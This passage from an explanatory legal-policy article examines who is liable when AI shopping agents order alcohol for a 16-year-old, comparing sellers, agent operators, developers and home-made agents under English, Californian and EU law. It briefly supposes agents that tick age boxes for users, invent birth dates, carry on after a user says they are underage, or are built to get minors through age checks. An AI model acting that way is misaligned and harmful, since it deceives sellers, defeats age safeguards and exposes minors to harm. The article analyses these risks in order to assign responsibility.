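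**A general assistant**, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, probably needs no alcohol licence if it only passes orders to licensed shops. The CMA's guidance covers how the operator treats its own users, so it can't mislead them about what the agent has checked. But Downes notes it is less clear who is responsible if such an assistant sends a shopper to a fraudulent retailer or misrepresents a product. Responsibility for an illegal sale to a minor is similarly unclear.

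Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, reject the idea that a company can push liability onto the AI agent itself. They are right, since an agent has no money and no legal existence. The operator isn't necessarily liable for every bad purchase, because the user or the seller may be responsible instead. Operators often write terms that hold users responsible, but the Future of Privacy Forum warns that courts may refuse to enforce terms that shift all responsibility to users. Such terms also can't stop an injured third party from suing.

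A developer that only supplies the model is less directly involved in the sale. The CMA holds the business that uses the agent responsible under consumer law, and a claim against the developer would need another basis, such as a defect in the model or a promise in a contract.

**An individual running a home-made agent** is both the operator and the user. If a 30-year-old writes a program that orders whisky, UETA's drafters would call it his tool, and he would normally have to pay for what it buys. If a 16-year-old in Leeds runs the program, he is the buyer and may have committed the offence of buying alcohol. The shop is still the seller and still needs a defence. Consumer law adds little, because neither individual is running a business.

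There may be nobody else to pursue. The developer of a freely available model may not know the program exists. Someone who gave the boy a program specifically to get him through age checks would be at greater legal risk, because that person knew what it was for. Home-made agents are also the hardest for shops to detect, so shops have good reason to use an age check that doesn't depend on recognising agents.

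| Arrangement | What existing authority supports | What is still only argument |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's own assistant | The seller answers for the sale and, in the CMA's view, for the assistant | How a company proves its "belief" when no employee saw the order |
| Delivery platform | A shop can lose its licence for a courier's failure in California | Whether the platform owes a duty to people hurt after a failed check |
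| General assistant | The operator must not mislead its own users | Whether it "buys" for a minor or "causes" the sale |
| Home-made agent | The user is generally responsible for the tool | Whether the model's developer has any responsibility |

### Should responsibility stay with the seller?

Supporters of the present arrangement can point out that it gives regulators one company to hold responsible. The seller profits from the sale, can refuse it and can lose its licence. If several companies were liable for the offence, each could blame the others, and a shop might relax its own checks because it expected the agent to catch minors. The seller is also easy to find, whereas the agent might be a program on a teenager's laptop.

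But the seller can't always tell that a minor is behind an order. In the grandfather's case, the shop wouldn't have known that a boy had spoken to the tablet, even if it had faced a larger fine. The shop could ask the mother to approve every order, and probably should when an agent places it, but this puts the whole burden on the one company that never received the boy's request.

Making agent operators share responsibility would put pressure on them to prevent sales to minors. One change to a popular agent could prevent underage orders at thousands of shops, including those with poor age checks. Shared responsibility would also discourage operators from building agents that answer age questions simply to complete more sales.

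The main objection to a general duty to prevent underage purchases, and probably a correct one, is that operators would respond by collecting ID from everyone or refusing restricted products altogether. Adults would lose either privacy or a lawful service, and large companies could afford the ID checks more easily than small ones.

A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. The seller would remain responsible for the sale, and the operator would be responsible only for what its agent did: answering an age question for the user, continuing after the user said they were underage, or concealing from the seller that an agent was ordering. An operator could meet this duty without identifying any of its users. The duty wouldn't catch a minor who didn't mention their age, so the seller's check would still matter. Home-made agents would remain largely out of reach.

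Patel (2026), in *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction*, suggests that payment companies may settle some of these questions before courts do. They can refuse to process agents' purchases that they find too risky or too hard to dispute fairly. Card rules assume that the cardholder takes part directly in the purchase, so Pinsent Masons expects retailers to face more chargebacks, in which the bank takes the payment back from the shop. A shop that sold gin to the son could lose both the gin and the payment, and still be prosecuted.

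### New rules and regulators' statements

The CMA's guidance mostly covers agents that businesses use, but its approach to customers' agents is similar. According to Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law*, the authority's starting point is that consumer law applies whether a person makes a decision or leaves it to a bot. This makes it risky for a shop to give important information only to the agent. Pinsent Masons suggests having the agent return the customer's own confirmation that they understood the information. An age check would need something stronger, since the agent could produce that confirmation itself.

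If UK ministers specify the age-check steps that protect sellers of vapes and tobacco, they could require the buyer to complete a check in person when an AI agent places the order. They would need Parliament's approval and, in some cases, the Welsh government's consent. Once England's licensing scheme begins, councils there will also be able to impose penalties of up to £2,500 on sellers that breach a licence condition.

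Since January 1, 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make operators liable for underage sales, because a company can still argue that it wasn't careless, that it didn't cause the harm or that somebody else was partly to blame.

In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can seek compensation from its maker without proving carelessness. The person must still show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A family might argue that a shopping agent is defective if it invents birth dates. The maker would probably reply that the alcohol caused the injury and the shop chose to sell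 it.

The table below applies these rules to five ways a 16-year-old might get gin. It assumes English law except where it mentions California. The last column shows who is most exposed to liability, but the outcome would depend on the evidence.

| What happened | Who could most easily have prevented it | Who can best prove what happened | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ticked the age box, and the shop made no other check | The shop | The shop and the operator | The shop, through a fine and perhaps its licence |
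| The son used his mother's verified account | The operator, or the mother by locking the tablet | The operator, from the conversation | The mother for the gin, or the shop if she wins a chargeback; the shop may also need a defence |
| The mother ordered the gin, and a courier gave it to the son | The delivery company | The delivery company, from its scan records | In California, the shop through its licence, and possibly the courier |
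| His 22-year-old sister told her agent to order it for him | The sister | The operator, from her instruction | The sister, for the gin and any fine |
| He ran a home-made agent with a false birth date | The shop | The shop, from its age-check records | The shop if it has no defence, and the boy through a fine of up to £1,000 |
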